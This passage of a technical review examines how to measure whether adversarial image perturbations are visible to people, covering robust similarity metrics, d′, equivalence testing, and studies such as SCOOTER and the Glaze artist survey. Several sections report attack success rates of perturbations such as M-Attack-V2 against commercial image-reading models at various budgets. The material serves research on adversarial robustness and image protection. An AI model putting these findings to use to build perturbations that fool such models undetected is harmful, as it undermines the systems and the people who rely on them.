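The usual remedy is to train the measure on perturbed images. Croce and colleagues describe two earlier attempts. R-LPIPS is LPIPS trained on adversarial examples. LipSim imitates DreamSim with a network whose output can change no more than its input does in $L_2$ distance, which lets researchers prove limits on what an attacker can do. On NIGHTS, both agree with people noticeably less often than DreamSim does.

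Croce and colleagues instead started from CLIP and trained its image encoder $\phi$ to keep its original output $\phi_{\text{orig}}$ even when somebody perturbs the picture:

$$\text{minimise } \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le 4/255} \big\|\phi_{\text{orig}}(x) - \phi(x+\delta)\big\|_2^2 .$$

The table gives the share of choices on which each measure agreed with people, before and after an attack of 4/255. BAPPS is a second collection of judgements, made on small image patches with distortions such as noise and blur.

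| Measure | NIGHTS | NIGHTS, attacked | BAPPS | BAPPS, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 87.2% | 0.0% | 68.2% | 0.0% |
| DreamSim | 96.2% | 0.5% | 73.1% | 0.0% |
| R-LPIPS | 71.6% | 16.2% | 72.8% | 7.0% |
| LipSim, most robust version | 85.1% | 32.8% | 73.1% | 7.0% |
| Robust CLIP | 90.6% | 74.3% | 74.0% | 19.0% |
| Robust CLIP, adjusted on NIGHTS | 95.3% | 85.6% | 74.9% | 30.2% |

Robust training normally lowers accuracy on clean images, but here it increased agreement with people even without an attack. Croce and colleagues found this for every CLIP and DINO network they tested without fine-tuning on NIGHTS. They suggest that the training suppresses features that mean nothing to people. When a search starts from a grey image and changes it to match a photograph's features, a robust encoder also produces a recognisable picture instead of noise.

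The training objective may also matter. Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, trained one type of network with different mixtures of two aims, classifying images and modelling what images look like. On BAPPS and five other comparisons with people, the best match always came from a mixture of the two. They also cite a figure of 83% for how consistently people answer the BAPPS questions, so the best robust measure's 75% is closer to the practical maximum than it appears.

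Robust CLIP still has weaknesses as a test for protected images. Under attack, it agreed with people in at most 30% of cases on BAPPS, whose distortions resemble protective perturbations more than the differences in NIGHTS do. That is better than DreamSim's 0% but worse than guessing.

The training may also make the measure insensitive to changes it should detect. The encoder learns to give the same output for every perturbation of up to 4 steps, visible or not. Half of Sen and colleagues' participants noticed the attack on the panda by the time it averaged about 4 steps. A robust measure works well for checking that two pictures have the same content despite tampering, but an artist who worries about faint texture needs a measure that responds to the tampering.

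### What a similarity score can establish

A norm measures the difference between two image files, and anyone can check it without relying on a neural network. Two attacks with the same limit on the largest change are equally constrained by that measure, so it is fair to compare how much damage they do, though one may be more visible than the other.

A score can also rank images by how visible their perturbations are, if the perturbations are all of one kind. If an artist tries one protection at five strengths, $L_2$ will probably rank the five versions correctly. Comparing different kinds of perturbation, such as a speckle and a recolouring, needs a measure more like LPIPS, but the evidence for LPIPS concerns averages over many images.

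A score can support a claim about visibility once researchers have calibrated it on people. Laidlaw and colleagues did this by using participants' answers to set limits at which different attacks were about equally noticeable. Such a calibration holds for the kinds of pictures, perturbations and viewing conditions in the study. A limit derived from one-second glimpses is likely to be too generous for a painting that people study at leisure. The calibration may also fail for a new attack that uses the calibrated measure in its search. It is sensible to check the result with a second measure that the search did not use, but perturbations that fool one network often fool others, so agreement between two networks is weaker evidence than it seems.

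No threshold on any of these measures shows that a particular image is indistinguishable from its original, because the just noticeable distance varies with the picture, the part of the picture and the pattern of the change. An average over a collection is even weaker evidence about a single painting, since the average can be good even when a few results are bad.

Even a perfect measure of visible difference would show only whether viewers can tell two images apart, not whether the altered image looks suspicious on its own or whether its owner would publish it.

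The alternative is to have a person judge similarity during the search. Salamati and colleagues wrote a program that repeatedly generates a few altered images, discards those that fail to fool the classifier and asks the user which of the rest look most like the original. The program uses only these choices to guide its search, so it needs no formula for similarity. In one version, the user chose two images out of four 180 times to produce a single adversarial example. At ten seconds a choice, that takes half an hour for an image no larger than 40 by 40 pixels.

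## Testing whether people notice a perturbation

Whether people notice a perturbation depends partly on the task they are given. Someone who sees nothing odd in a perturbed painting on its own may spot faint ripples at once when the original is beside it. The task therefore has to match the kind of sameness the researcher wants to establish.

### The main tasks

In a same-or-different task, people see two images and say whether they are identical. Some of the pairs must be identical, because otherwise "different" would always be the right answer. In a forced choice, people see the clean and the perturbed version and pick the altered one, guessing if necessary. They can also look at a single image and say whether somebody has altered it, or rate it on a scale from "definitely modified" to "definitely real".

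| Task | What people compare the image with | Notion of sameness |
|---|---|---|
| Same or different | the other version | indistinguishable |
| Choosing the altered image of two | the other version | indistinguishable, if people know what an alteration looks like |
| Judging one image alone | their idea of a normal picture | unsuspicious |
| Rating one image on a scale | their idea of a normal picture | unsuspicious, with degrees of doubt |

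A researcher would test whether the content is the same by asking people what each version shows. Only the owner can say whether the perturbed version is acceptable.

A forced choice can miss a visible difference, because people may see that two versions differ without knowing which is the original. *Psychophysical Evaluation of Human Performance in Detecting Digital Face Image Manipulations* (Nichols, Rathgeb and colleagues, 2022) describes a task called ABX that avoids this problem. People look at A and B, then at a third image X that matches one of them, and say which one it matches. They have to tell the versions apart and remember them, but they don't have to know which is the original.

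### Hits, false alarms and d′

Suppose people call 60% of the perturbed images "altered". This hit rate, $H$, is hard to interpret without the false-alarm rate, $F$, the share of clean images they call "altered". If $F$ is also 60%, the perturbation has made no difference to their answers.

The measure d′ ("d-prime") combines the two rates:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F).$$

The function $z$ converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. In the theory behind the formula, every image gives the viewer an impression of how altered it looks, and this impression varies at random. A perturbation raises the average impression by d′ standard deviations. The viewer answers "altered" whenever the impression exceeds a personal cut-off. Cautious viewers have a higher cut-off than suspicious ones, but the formula gives the same d′ for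 both if they see equally well.

Three invented viewers show how this works.

| Viewer | Hits | False alarms | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 40% | 0.25 + 0.25 ≈ 0.5 |
| B | 60% | 10% | 0.25 + 1.28 ≈ 1.5 |
| C | 90% | 40% | 1.28 + 0.25 ≈ 1.5 |

A and B have the same hit rate, but B is much better at telling perturbed images from clean ones. B and C are equally good at this, but C is more willing to answer "altered". If a study reported only hit rates, C would wrongly appear to be the best at telling the images apart, and A and B would wrongly appear equally good.

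A forced choice is easier because people see two images, so the difference between the $z$ values has to be divided by $\sqrt{2}$. Here $H$ can be the share of "left" answers when the altered image is on the left, and $F$ the share of "left" answers when it is on the right.

Nichols and colleagues tested 227 people on portraits with swapped, blended or retouched faces, of the kind a criminal might submit for a passport. People were right 75% of the time in a forced choice, but only 63% of the time in a version of ABX, where they saw a labelled genuine portrait and a labelled manipulated one before judging a third. Average d′ was nearly the same, at 1.07 for the forced choice and 1.02 for ABX, so the gap in accuracy probably reflects the difficulty of the tasks more than the visibility of the manipulations. The ABX value would change, though, under a different model of how people make the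 comparison.

### Detection thresholds

The stronger a perturbation is, the more often people detect it. The curve that relates strength to the share of correct answers is called the psychometric function. In a forced choice it starts at 50%, where people are guessing, and rises towards 100%. Alabau-Bosque and colleagues fitted the curve

$$p(s) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2\left(1+e^{-k(s-s_\tau)}\right)},$$

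where $s$ is the strength of the distortion, $k$ is the steepness of the curve and $s_\tau$ is the detection threshold. At the threshold, people are right 75% of the time. To find it for distorted photographs, five observers judged 20 strengths 15 times each, which came to 1,500 choices.

A perturbation below this threshold can still be visible. Someone who sees the change in half of the pairs and guesses in the rest will be right 75% of the time, which corresponds to a d′ of about 0.95 in a forced-choice test. Describing a perturbation as "just below the detection threshold" might therefore mislead an artist, since viewers could still see it in almost half of the comparisons.

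The order in which people see the perturbation strengths also affects the measured threshold. Nichols and colleagues cite a finding that thresholds differ slightly but systematically between sequences of increasing and decreasing strength. Participants in Sen and colleagues' study strengthened a perturbation until they noticed it, so the study mostly measured in one direction. A random order avoids the problem but takes many trials, most of them far from the threshold. In an adaptive test, the program weakens the perturbation after correct answers and strengthens it after mistakes, so most trials fall near the threshold.

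### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

Suppose that ten people each make five choices between a clean and a perturbed image, and 29 of the 50 choices are correct. People who were guessing would do at least this well about 16% of the time, so the result does not differ significantly from chance. But it does not show that the images look the same, because the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 44% to 72%, and a perturbation that people pick out 70% of the time is easy enough to see. An ordinary significance test assumes that there is no difference unless the data show otherwise, so a researcher who wanted to find no difference could do so by testing very few people.

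Large studies have the opposite problem. If people got 5,200 of 10,000 choices right, the difference from chance would be highly significant, although 52% is very close to guessing.

An equivalence test starts from the opposite assumption, that the difference is large enough to matter. The researcher decides in advance how large that is, and then needs enough evidence to reject the assumption. If anything up to 55% correct is tolerable, a result of 29 correct answers out of 50 fails the test because the true rate could easily be above 55%, whereas 5,200 out of 10,000 passes.

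Fazlija and colleagues apply this to ratings. Let $g$ be the average rating of real images minus the average rating of altered ones, and let $\Delta$ be the tolerance. Their procedure consists of two one-sided tests, which have to reject both

$$g < -\Delta \qquad \text{and} \qquad g > \Delta .$$

With the usual 5% significance level, this amounts to checking whether the 90% confidence interval for $g$ lies entirely between $-\Delta$ and $\Delta$. Fewer participants make the interval wider, so a small study is now less likely to appear to prove that nobody can see the change.

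### SCOOTER's protocol

Fazlija and colleagues built SCOOTER, the framework whose definition limits how suspicious an altered image may look, around this test. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and applied three checks:

1. *Colour vision.* Participants looked at five patterns of coloured dots, four with a hidden digit and one without. A single mistake ended the study.
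2. *Comprehension.* From six pairs of photographs, participants had to pick the edited one at least five times. The researchers had made these edits by hand, with filters, noise and recolouring, so that nobody would learn the marks of a particular attack.
3. *Attention.* The images in the main task included three heavily damaged photographs and three that contained a written instruction to choose a certain answer. Failing two of the six led to exclusion.

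The first experiment started with 128 people. Seventeen failed the colour check, 16 failed the comprehension check, 5 failed the attention check and 16 dropped out for other reasons, which left 74. All the participants had told Prolific that they were not colour-blind. Many of those who failed the colour check never used the answer "I don't see a digit", so Fazlija and colleagues suspect that some were inattentive rather than colour-blind.

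The comprehension check probably raises the detection rate, because people who cannot spot a crude edit never reach the main task. This suits an artist who worries about attentive viewers, but is less suitable for estimating how much of the general public would notice a perturbation.

In the main task, each participant rated 50 real photographs and 50 altered by one attack, along with the six attention checks, on the scale from −2 (modified) to +2 (real). The program drew the photographs at random from a set of 2,966, so a participant did not necessarily see both versions of a picture. The whole study took about 18 minutes and paid £2.70. The statistical model used in the analysis accounts for different people having rated different images.

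To decide how many participants they needed, Fazlija and colleagues drew 50 million random groups of 50 people from each of their first three experiments. The average rating of real images had a standard deviation of at most 0.036 between groups. It varied most in the SemAdv experiment, where the most extreme groups averaged 0.75 and 1.11. They concluded that 50 people were enough and that a tolerance of 0.2 would cover ordinary fluctuations. But the groups overlapped heavily, since each contained 50 of only 61 or 74 people. Correcting for the overlap raises the standard deviation to about 0.06.

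That is still small. However, the simulation measured how stable the averages are, not the power of the equivalence test, which is the chance that an attack whose changes really are unnoticeable would pass. With 50 participants, such an attack might sometimes fail. This would matter for a close result, but none was close.

### Six attacks, none of them imperceptible

In the six experiments, 346 participants gave 34,600 ratings, half of them for real images. Three of the attacks change colours, and the other three use diffusion models. AdvPP is the method that Zhang, Zhang and Wischik used to produce natural variations of a photograph.

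| Attack | Fooled the classifier | Real images | Altered images | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemAdv (colour) | 14% | 0.92 | −1.06 | 1.98 |
| cAdv (colour) | 31% | 0.92 | −1.67 | 2.59 |
| NCF (colour) | 92% | 1.03 | −1.69 | 2.72 |
| DiffAttack (diffusion) | 45% | 1.00 | −1.39 | 2.39 |
| AdvPP (diffusion) | 8% | 0.59 | −0.52 | 1.11 |
| ACA (diffusion) | 43% | 0.72 | −1.16 | 1.87 |

Even the smallest gap is more than five times the tolerance. All six attacks failed the equivalence test, because it could not rule out that the altered images looked less real by more than 0.2.

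Failing an equivalence test does not prove that a difference exists, just as failing an ordinary test does not prove that there is none. Fazlija and colleagues treat the failures as significant evidence that the attacks are visible. They are right in this case because the half of the test for a gap smaller than 0.2 gave a p-value of 1.000 for every attack, so the reverse test, for a gap larger than 0.2, would give a p-value of practically zero.

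The ratings of real images also varied between experiments. They were lowest in the AdvPP and ACA experiments, where participants took about 23 minutes instead of 18 or 19. People seem to become more suspicious of all images when alterations are harder to spot, which on a rating scale is equivalent to a higher false-alarm rate. This affects the ranking, because SemAdv's altered images were rated slightly more real than ACA's, but ACA had the smaller gap between ratings of real and altered images.

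Fazlija and colleagues had expected the more sophisticated attacks to be harder to see, but this was only partly true. AdvPP was the least visible, but SemAdv, which only shifts the picture's hue and saturation, was harder to see than DiffAttack and much harder to see than the other two colour attacks. The attacks that fooled the classifier most often were not the hardest for people to notice. NCF had the highest success rate but was the most visible, and AdvPP rarely succeeded.

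These attacks all targeted a classifier that its developers had trained to resist small perturbations, which probably forced the attacks to make larger changes. None of them was designed to protect an image from a generator, and all could change colours by any amount. The same method can be used to test protected images, but the rates measured for these attacks don't apply to them. Parts of the instructions would also have to change, because SCOOTER tells participants that an unmodified image looks as if it came straight from a camera and that unnatural colours are a sign of editing. By that standard, most unperturbed paintings would count as modified.

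### AI models as substitutes for human raters

A SCOOTER study costs about £215 for each attack, so Fazlija and colleagues also tried GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that can read images, as a cheaper rater. They gave it a version of the participants' instructions and asked it to rate each image separately, which would cost about $4.90 for 2,966 images. An altered image counts as flagged if its rating is below zero.

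| Attack | Flagged by GPT-4o | Gap, GPT-4o | Gap, people |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemAdv | 89% | 2.71 | 1.98 |
| cAdv | 90% | 3.22 | 2.59 |
| NCF | 95% | 3.31 | 2.72 |
| DiffAttack | 89% | 3.32 | 2.39 |
| AdvPP | 29% | 1.31 | 1.11 |
| ACA | 61% | 2.44 | 1.87 |

GPT-4o consistently flagged the images from four of the six attacks, but it missed most AdvPP images and more than a third of the ACA images. Fazlija and colleagues conclude that it can serve as a rough first screen. This seems reasonable, because if the model flags nearly everything an attack produces, there is little point in paying people to confirm that the changes are visible.

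The low figure for AdvPP is partly due to the cut-off, though. GPT-4o gave real photographs an average of 1.81, and only about 4% of them failed to get a positive rating, so it seems very reluctant to rate images negatively. With hits of 29% and false alarms of at most 4%, its d′ for AdvPP is at least 1.2, which means it did detect a difference. The gaps between its ratings of clean and altered images are also larger than people's for all six attacks, and GPT-4o and people ranked the same three attacks, AdvPP, ACA and SemAdv, as the least visible, in the same order. Comparing the model's ratings of altered images with its ratings of clean ones would therefore be a better screen than counting negative ratings.

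A good result from an AI rater does not show that people would miss the change. A perturbation can fool the rater, as M-Attack did with GPT-4o. A model could also detect a regular pattern too faint for people to see, and so reject an image that every viewer would accept. Current models might make different errors from GPT-4o, which is now old, but both kinds remain possible in principle.

Fazlija and colleagues also compared people's ratings with fifteen formulas that measure an altered image against its original. TOPIQ agreed with people most consistently, but its correlation with their ratings of individual images was rarely above 0.3. A close relative of FID even ranked NCF as the most realistic attack. This may be another effect of set size, since NCF produced about 2,700 successful images and AdvPP only about 240.

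### Single images at four budgets

The attacks in SCOOTER had no budget, so the study cannot show how visible a perturbation of 8/255 is. Redgrave and Czajka (2025) tested this in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* with 330 people, also recruited through Prolific. The researchers perturbed 224-by-224-pixel photographs of birds to fool one of two classifiers, with budgets of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255.

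Participants first saw an unperturbed picture together with one perturbed at 8/255. They then saw a second pair, with a perturbation of 1/255, to show that the difference could be hard to see. After that, they judged 50 images one at a time. These were ten bird photographs, each shown unperturbed and at all four perturbation budgets.

At 8/255, people identified more than 80% of the perturbed images, and at 4/255 they identified a majority. They did poorly at 2/255 and almost always missed the perturbation at 1/255. Redgrave and Czajka conclude that a perturbation of 8/255 may be too easy to notice for an attack to count as successful.

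They plot the false-alarm rate for clean images next to these rates but base their conclusions on the hits. The false-alarm rate was probably low, because people rarely called images with a perturbation of 1/255 perturbed, and they are unlikely to have called the clean versions perturbed more often. With a hit rate of 80%, a false-alarm rate of 10% would give a d′ of 2.1, and a rate of 20% would give 1.7. Either d′ would mean that a perturbation of 8/255 is quite visible to people who are looking for it.

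Two features of the design may have made the perturbation more visible than it would be on an artist's website. Each bird appeared five times, so participants could compare an image with their memory of the others. Four out of five images were perturbed, and participants who noticed this would have good reason to answer "perturbed" when in doubt, which would raise both hits and false alarms.

### Pairs of images at a glance

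Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) report a much more reassuring figure in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological*. They computed perturbations that change the activity of neurons in a monkey's visual cortex, then checked whether people could see them. Fifty participants on Mechanical Turk saw two images for a tenth of a second each, separated by a tenth of a second of grey, and said whether the images were completely identical.

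Each perturbed image was used in four trials: clean then perturbed, perturbed then clean, clean twice and perturbed twice. Half of the pairs were identical, so someone who always gave the same answer would be right 50% of the time. For perturbations with an $L_2$ norm of 1, people were right 51% of the time. On one trial in ten they saw two entirely different photographs, and they got 97.4% of these right, so they were paying attention. But these trials do not show that they could have seen a fine pattern in so short a time.

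The perturbations were also tiny. In a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, an $L_2$ norm of 1 means a typical change of about 0.7 steps out of 255 per colour value. Changing every value by 8 steps gives a norm of 12.2, and turning a single pixel from black to white gives 1.73. So the 51% result does not conflict with the detection rate of more than 80% that Redgrave and Czajka found at 8/255.

| Study | Task | Size of change | Result | What it supports |
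|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | same or different, 0.1 seconds per image | $L_2$ of 1 | 51% correct | nearly indistinguishable at a glance |
| Redgrave and Czajka | one image at a time, after examples | up to 8/255 | over 80% detected at 8/255 | visible to people who know what to look for |
| Fazlija and colleagues | rating one image at a time | no limit | all six outside the tolerance | suspicious to people who expect some edited images |

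A same-or-different task is the most sensitive of the three if people have enough time. If they find no difference under good conditions, the altered image will also pass as unsuspicious, provided that the original does. But an image can pass as unsuspicious and still differ noticeably from the original. Even if people had given real and altered images the same ratings in SCOOTER, they might have seen the difference with both versions side by side. Showing images for a tenth of a second is not enough to establish that people would see no difference in a painting they can study for as long as they like.

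### How the conditions change the answer

*Zoom and screen.* People with normal vision can separate details about one arcminute (a sixtieth of a degree) apart. A desktop pixel a quarter of a millimetre wide covers about 1.4 arcminutes when seen from 60 centimetres, while a phone pixel 0.055 millimetres wide covers about 0.6 when seen from 30 centimetres. Speckle that varies from pixel to pixel may therefore be visible on the desktop but blur into an even surface on the phone. Zooming in to double the size makes it visible on both. Fazlija and colleagues excluded phones and asked participants to set their screens to full brightness, but they could not control the resolution.

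*Time.* SCOOTER found that faster participants were more accurate, and the experiment with portraits found the same for faster answers. This does not mean that looking longer makes people less accurate. Nichols and colleagues showed the portraits for a fixed time and measured how long people then took to decide. Answers within three seconds were the most accurate, and those that took more than eight or nine seconds were little better than guessing, presumably because people hesitate when they have seen nothing clear.

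The instructions given to participants can affect whether they notice a perturbation. Fazlija and colleagues advertised their study with the question "How good are you at detecting modified images?" and offered a place on a leaderboard, so their participants were looking for edits, which visitors to an artist's website have no reason to do. The exact wording can matter too. Nichols and colleagues describe a study that replaced a question about "digitally manipulated" images with one about "face morphs", and suggest this may partly explain why its participants did worse than those in an earlier study.

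In a 2021 study by Nightingale and colleagues, which Nichols and colleagues review, training raised people's d′ for blended faces from 0.21 to 0.53. Regular viewers of protected art may likewise learn to recognise the texture that a particular program leaves. If so, a perturbation that passes a test today could become noticeable once many artists use the same program.

*Choice of observers.* Experience in a related job may help less than expected. In the matching task on the portraits, self-described specialised professionals in fields such as biometrics scored 60.6%, slightly below the 64% for people with basic experience. Painters may still have an advantage with paintings, since they know how a brushstroke should look. A study meant to predict complaints from other artists should therefore recruit artists.

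### What an average can hide

Suppose that 10% of viewers always see a perturbation and the other 90% never do. In a forced choice, the first group will be right every time and the second group half of the time, for an average of 55%. This is close to the 50% expected from guessing, and with enough participants it could pass an equivalence test whose tolerance is slightly more than five percentage points, even though one viewer in ten sees the perturbation in every image.

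Individual scores in the portrait experiment ranged from 41% to 96% correct, with an average of 75%, and Nichols and colleagues conclude that people differ widely in this ability. Chance explains part of the spread. Each person made only 27 forced choices, so scores would have a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points even if everyone had equal ability. The observed standard deviation was 11 points, which leaves about 7 for real differences between people. Identifying sharp-eyed viewers requires more trials per person. Someone who picks the altered image in all 20 of 20 pairs is almost certainly not guessing, since guessing would produce that result about one time in a million.

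Averages over images have a similar weakness. SCOOTER collected many ratings for each attack, but spread them over so many images that each image received few. For NCF, 61 people gave 3,050 ratings to about 2,700 altered images, or little more than one rating per image. That is enough to conclude that NCF's changes are generally visible, but almost no help in finding the few images where they are not. AdvPP had about ten ratings per image, which is enough to identify an image with obvious changes but too few to confirm that an image's changes go unnoticed.

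Certifying a single painting takes far more people. Suppose the researcher wants to show that viewers pick the perturbed version less than 55% of the time, and each person makes only one choice so that nobody can learn the pattern. If the perturbation is invisible, the researcher needs about 620 people for an 80% chance of passing the test.

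## Whether the same image can satisfy both conditions

Suppose a researcher perturbs 100 paintings. A generator fails on 60 of them, and viewers notice nothing odd about 60 of them. As few as 20 paintings may have both properties, because the 40 that have no effect on the generator could all be among the 60 that look untouched. More generally, if a share $a$ of the images meets the failure condition and a share $b$ meets the similarity condition, the share $J$ that meets both satisfies

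$$\max(0,\; a+b-1) \;\le\; J \;\le\; \min(a,\, b).$$

$J$ could plausibly be at the lower end of this range. A perturbation that changes a picture very little will be hard to see but will usually do little harm, so the images that pass one test may tend to fail the other. Finding $J$ requires running both tests on the same files.

A researcher can estimate $J$ for a collection of paintings by showing each file to only a few people, running the same file through the generator, and counting how often a failure coincides with an answer of "not altered". The pictures must also include clean versions, so that the researcher can measure false alarms.

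### Drawing failure against visibility

Raising the budget usually makes the model fail more often but also makes the perturbation easier to see, so a test at a single budget shows only one point on this trade-off. *Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space* (Lyu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from face swapping, where a program puts one person's face onto a picture of somebody else. When the budget for an existing attack called TAIG rose from 0.02 to 0.05 of the colour range (about 5 and 13 steps out of 255), its success rate rose from 12% to 49% and the noise became more noticeable.

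To draw the whole curve, a researcher would:

1. Perturb the same clean images at several budgets.
2. Measure at each budget how much more often the model fails than it does on the clean images.
3. Have people judge the same files, mixed with clean ones.
4. Plot one point per budget, with visibility on the horizontal axis and failure on the vertical axis.

The protection with the higher curve is better because it does more harm at the same visibility. If the curves cross, the better choice depends on how much visible change the owner will accept.

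Shan and colleagues' study of Glaze contains two points on such a curve. Raising the LPIPS budget from 0.05 to 0.2 added only 2.8 percentage points to the protection's rated success, while the share of artists willing to publish the protected picture fell from over 92% to 32.8%. The protection figures alone would favour the higher budget, but almost nobody who saw both sets of figures would choose it.

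### What the artists in the Glaze survey agreed to

To get the 92% figure, Shan and colleagues showed each of 1,156 artists three randomly chosen pairs of original and protected artworks. They asked whether the artist would be willing to post the protected version on a personal website instead of the original, and counted the answers "willing" and "very willing". Elsewhere they describe this result as artists finding the perturbations small enough not to disrupt the value of their art.

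The question measures whether artists find the picture acceptable, not whether they can see the change. Shan and colleagues call the perturbation at 0.2 clearly visible, but nearly a third of artists accepted it. One participant wrote that they were willing to sacrifice some image quality for protection, and more than 80% said they already used more disruptive methods, such as watermarks or low resolution.

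The answers therefore reflect both how the picture looks and how much the artist fears imitation. This awkwardly ties the similarity condition to the failure condition, because the artists accepted the change in return for protection. If the protection stops working once an imitator processes the file, as Hönig and colleagues found, the artists lose their reason for accepting the change. The participants also came from professional networks in which many people were already worried about AI, and 91% had read about AI art extensively. Artists with less to fear might have tolerated less change to their images.

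At a budget of 0.03, the share of willing artists was only slightly higher, at 94.3%. The remaining 6% may dislike even a faint change, or they may have had another reason, such as not wanting to post art online at all. A few pairs of identical pictures would have helped to separate these explanations. Because the program chose the pairs at random, most artists were presumably judging other people's work, and they may be fussier about their own. A later version of Glaze reportedly makes more visible changes, so the 92% may not apply to it.

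### Missed perturbations or reluctant viewers

Zhao and colleagues asked people whether they could see the perturbations made by M-Attack-V2, the attack on models that describe images in words. Participants saw 50 pictures in random order, 25 perturbed and 25 clean, and labelled each "perturbed" or "clean". The results are averages over ten groups of users. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates.

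| Budget | Perturbed images identified | Clean images identified | d′ | All answers that were "perturbed" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 27.4% | 93.1% | 0.88 | 17% |
| 16/255 | 42% | 98% | 1.85 | 22% |

Zhao and colleagues point out that at 16/255, 58% of the perturbed images passed the check even though people were looking for perturbations. But people also called only 2% of the clean images perturbed. Half the images were perturbed, yet participants called only 22% of all the images perturbed, which suggests that they gave that answer only when they were sure. A viewer with the same d′ of 1.85 who was not reluctant to answer "perturbed" would label about 82% of the images correctly. At 8/255 the figure is 67%, so the weaker perturbation was harder to see, though people still did better than guessing.

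This calculation assumes that all the perturbed images are about equally visible as perturbed. The same percentages would also result if roughly 41% of them had obvious flaws and the rest looked exactly like clean images. In that case, viewers' reluctance to flag images would explain little of the result, and more than half of the images would meet the similarity condition. Results for individual images could distinguish these cases. Nearly all viewers would flag the same images if only some had obvious flaws, but reluctant viewers would flag different images if the perturbations were equally visible.

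The 27.4% at 8/255 is also far below the rate of more than 80% that Redgrave and Czajka found at the same budget after showing participants examples. The attacks and pictures differed too, so it's hard to say how much of the gap is due to the task.

### How many images could meet both conditions

An attacker can send the same M-Attack-V2 file to any commercial model. The file looks the same to people each time, but it may fool one model and not another. Zhao and colleagues used their similarity score to measure how often the attack succeeded at several budgets. Combining those results with the share of perturbed images that people failed to flag gives the following limits on $J$.

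| Model | Budget | Attack succeeds | Not flagged | Both, at least | Both, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 8/255 | 44% | 73% | 17% | 44% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 16/255 | 68% | 58% | 26% | 58% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 8/255 | 69% | 73% | 42% | 69% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 16/255 | 94% | 58% | 52% | 58% |
| Grok 4.7 | 8/255 | 98% | 73% | 71% | 73% |
| Grok 4.7 | 16/255 | 100% | 58% | 58% | 58% |

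With Grok 4.7, the attack almost always succeeds, so whether an image meets both conditions depends almost entirely on the viewers, and the smaller budget is clearly better for the attacker. For GPT-6 Astra, the ranges for the two budgets overlap, so we can't tell from separate averages whether the larger budget produces more or fewer images that meet both conditions.

The limits assume that the 25 perturbed images in the user study were typical of the 100 in the attack tests. They also count a perturbed image as the same as the original if a cautious viewer who sees it alone does not call it perturbed. By that weak standard, the figures for Grok are good evidence that one image can meet both conditions. They aren't evidence that the perturbed image would look the same next to the original. Also, whether a model describes a picture wrongly may have no bearing on whether a generator can imitate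 it.

At 4/255 the attack still succeeded on 57% of images with Grok 4.7, but on only 13% with GPT-6 Astra. The user study covered only the two larger budgets. It would be worth testing people at 4/255 too, where an attack on a vulnerable model might succeed without even attentive viewers noticing.

### The same budget can look very different

In a second study, Zhao and colleagues compared four attacks, all with a budget of 16/255. Ten participants each saw ten images from each attack and picked the 20 that looked most perturbed. The table also shows each attack's typical change per colour value (the root mean square) and its success rate on GPT-6 Astra in the main experiment.

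| Attack | Typical change, in steps | Picked as perturbed | Success on GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnyAttack | 14.5 | 84% | 28% |
| SSA-CWA | 15.3 | 54% | 11% |
| M-Attack | 9.2 | 30% | 40% |
| M-Attack-V2 | 11.2 | 32% | 60% |

Participants were told that exactly half of the 40 images were perturbed and had to pick 20, but all 40 were perturbed. The four percentages therefore average 50% however visible the perturbations are, so they are not detection rates.

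People picked images from AnyAttack almost three times as often as images from M-Attack, although both attacks had the same budget. This is partly because AnyAttack uses more of its budget. But SSA-CWA makes slightly larger changes than AnyAttack, and people picked its images much less often, so the pattern of the changes must matter too.

The two attacks that people picked most often were also the least successful. Strengthening an attack makes it more visible and more harmful, but one attack can be more visible than another without doing more harm. Even at equal $\varepsilon$, one attack may be easy to see and another hard to see.

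M-Attack and M-Attack-V2 can be compared at nearly equal visibility. Participants picked 30% of M-Attack's images and 32% of M-Attack-V2's, and the attacks succeeded 40% and 60% of the time, respectively. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the newer attack's larger changes make no difference to people. With ten participants and a reported spread of 8 to 10 points, the study could easily have missed a five-point difference in visibility, but a difference that small would probably not explain a 20-point lead in success.

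### Adjusting for visibility without viewers

Researchers who protect pictures from image editors often compare visibility with computed scores. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Image Immunization against Diffusion-based Image Editing via Semantic Injection*, developed a single perturbation that an owner can add to any picture. It should make the editor treat every picture as if it showed some chosen target, such as a tiger. To find it, they minimised

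$$\mathbb{E}\sum_{l}\Big[\big\|A_l(x+\delta,\, t_{\text{tgt}}) - A_l(x_{\text{tgt}},\, t_{\text{tgt}})\big\|_2^2 \;-\; \big\|A_l(x+\delta,\, t) - A_l(x,\, t)\big\|_2^2\Big]$$

over many training pictures. Here $A_l$ is the output of the denoiser's cross-attention in block $l$, $t$ is the picture's own caption and $t_{\text{tgt}}$ is the target's. The first term makes the perturbed picture resemble a picture of a tiger inside the denoiser, and the second moves it away from its own clean version.

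They limited their perturbation to 10/255 and the methods that compute a new perturbation for each picture to 16/255. Their data-free version uses only the first term and trains on synthetic jigsaw patterns instead of real pictures. In the table, PSNR and the first LPIPS column compare the protected picture with the original, so they approximate how visible the perturbation is. The last column compares edits of the protected picture with edits of the original, and a higher value means more disruption.

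| Protection | Budget | PSNR | LPIPS from original | LPIPS between edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoGuard, encoder attack | 16/255 | 28.7 dB | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| PhotoGuard, diffusion attack | 16/255 | 27.8 dB | 0.43 | 0.55 |
| Semantic Attack | 16/255 | 30.8 dB | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| Universal, data-free | 10/255 | 31.2 dB | 0.32 | 0.56 |
| Universal, full | 10/255 | 29.4 dB | 0.36 | 0.61 |

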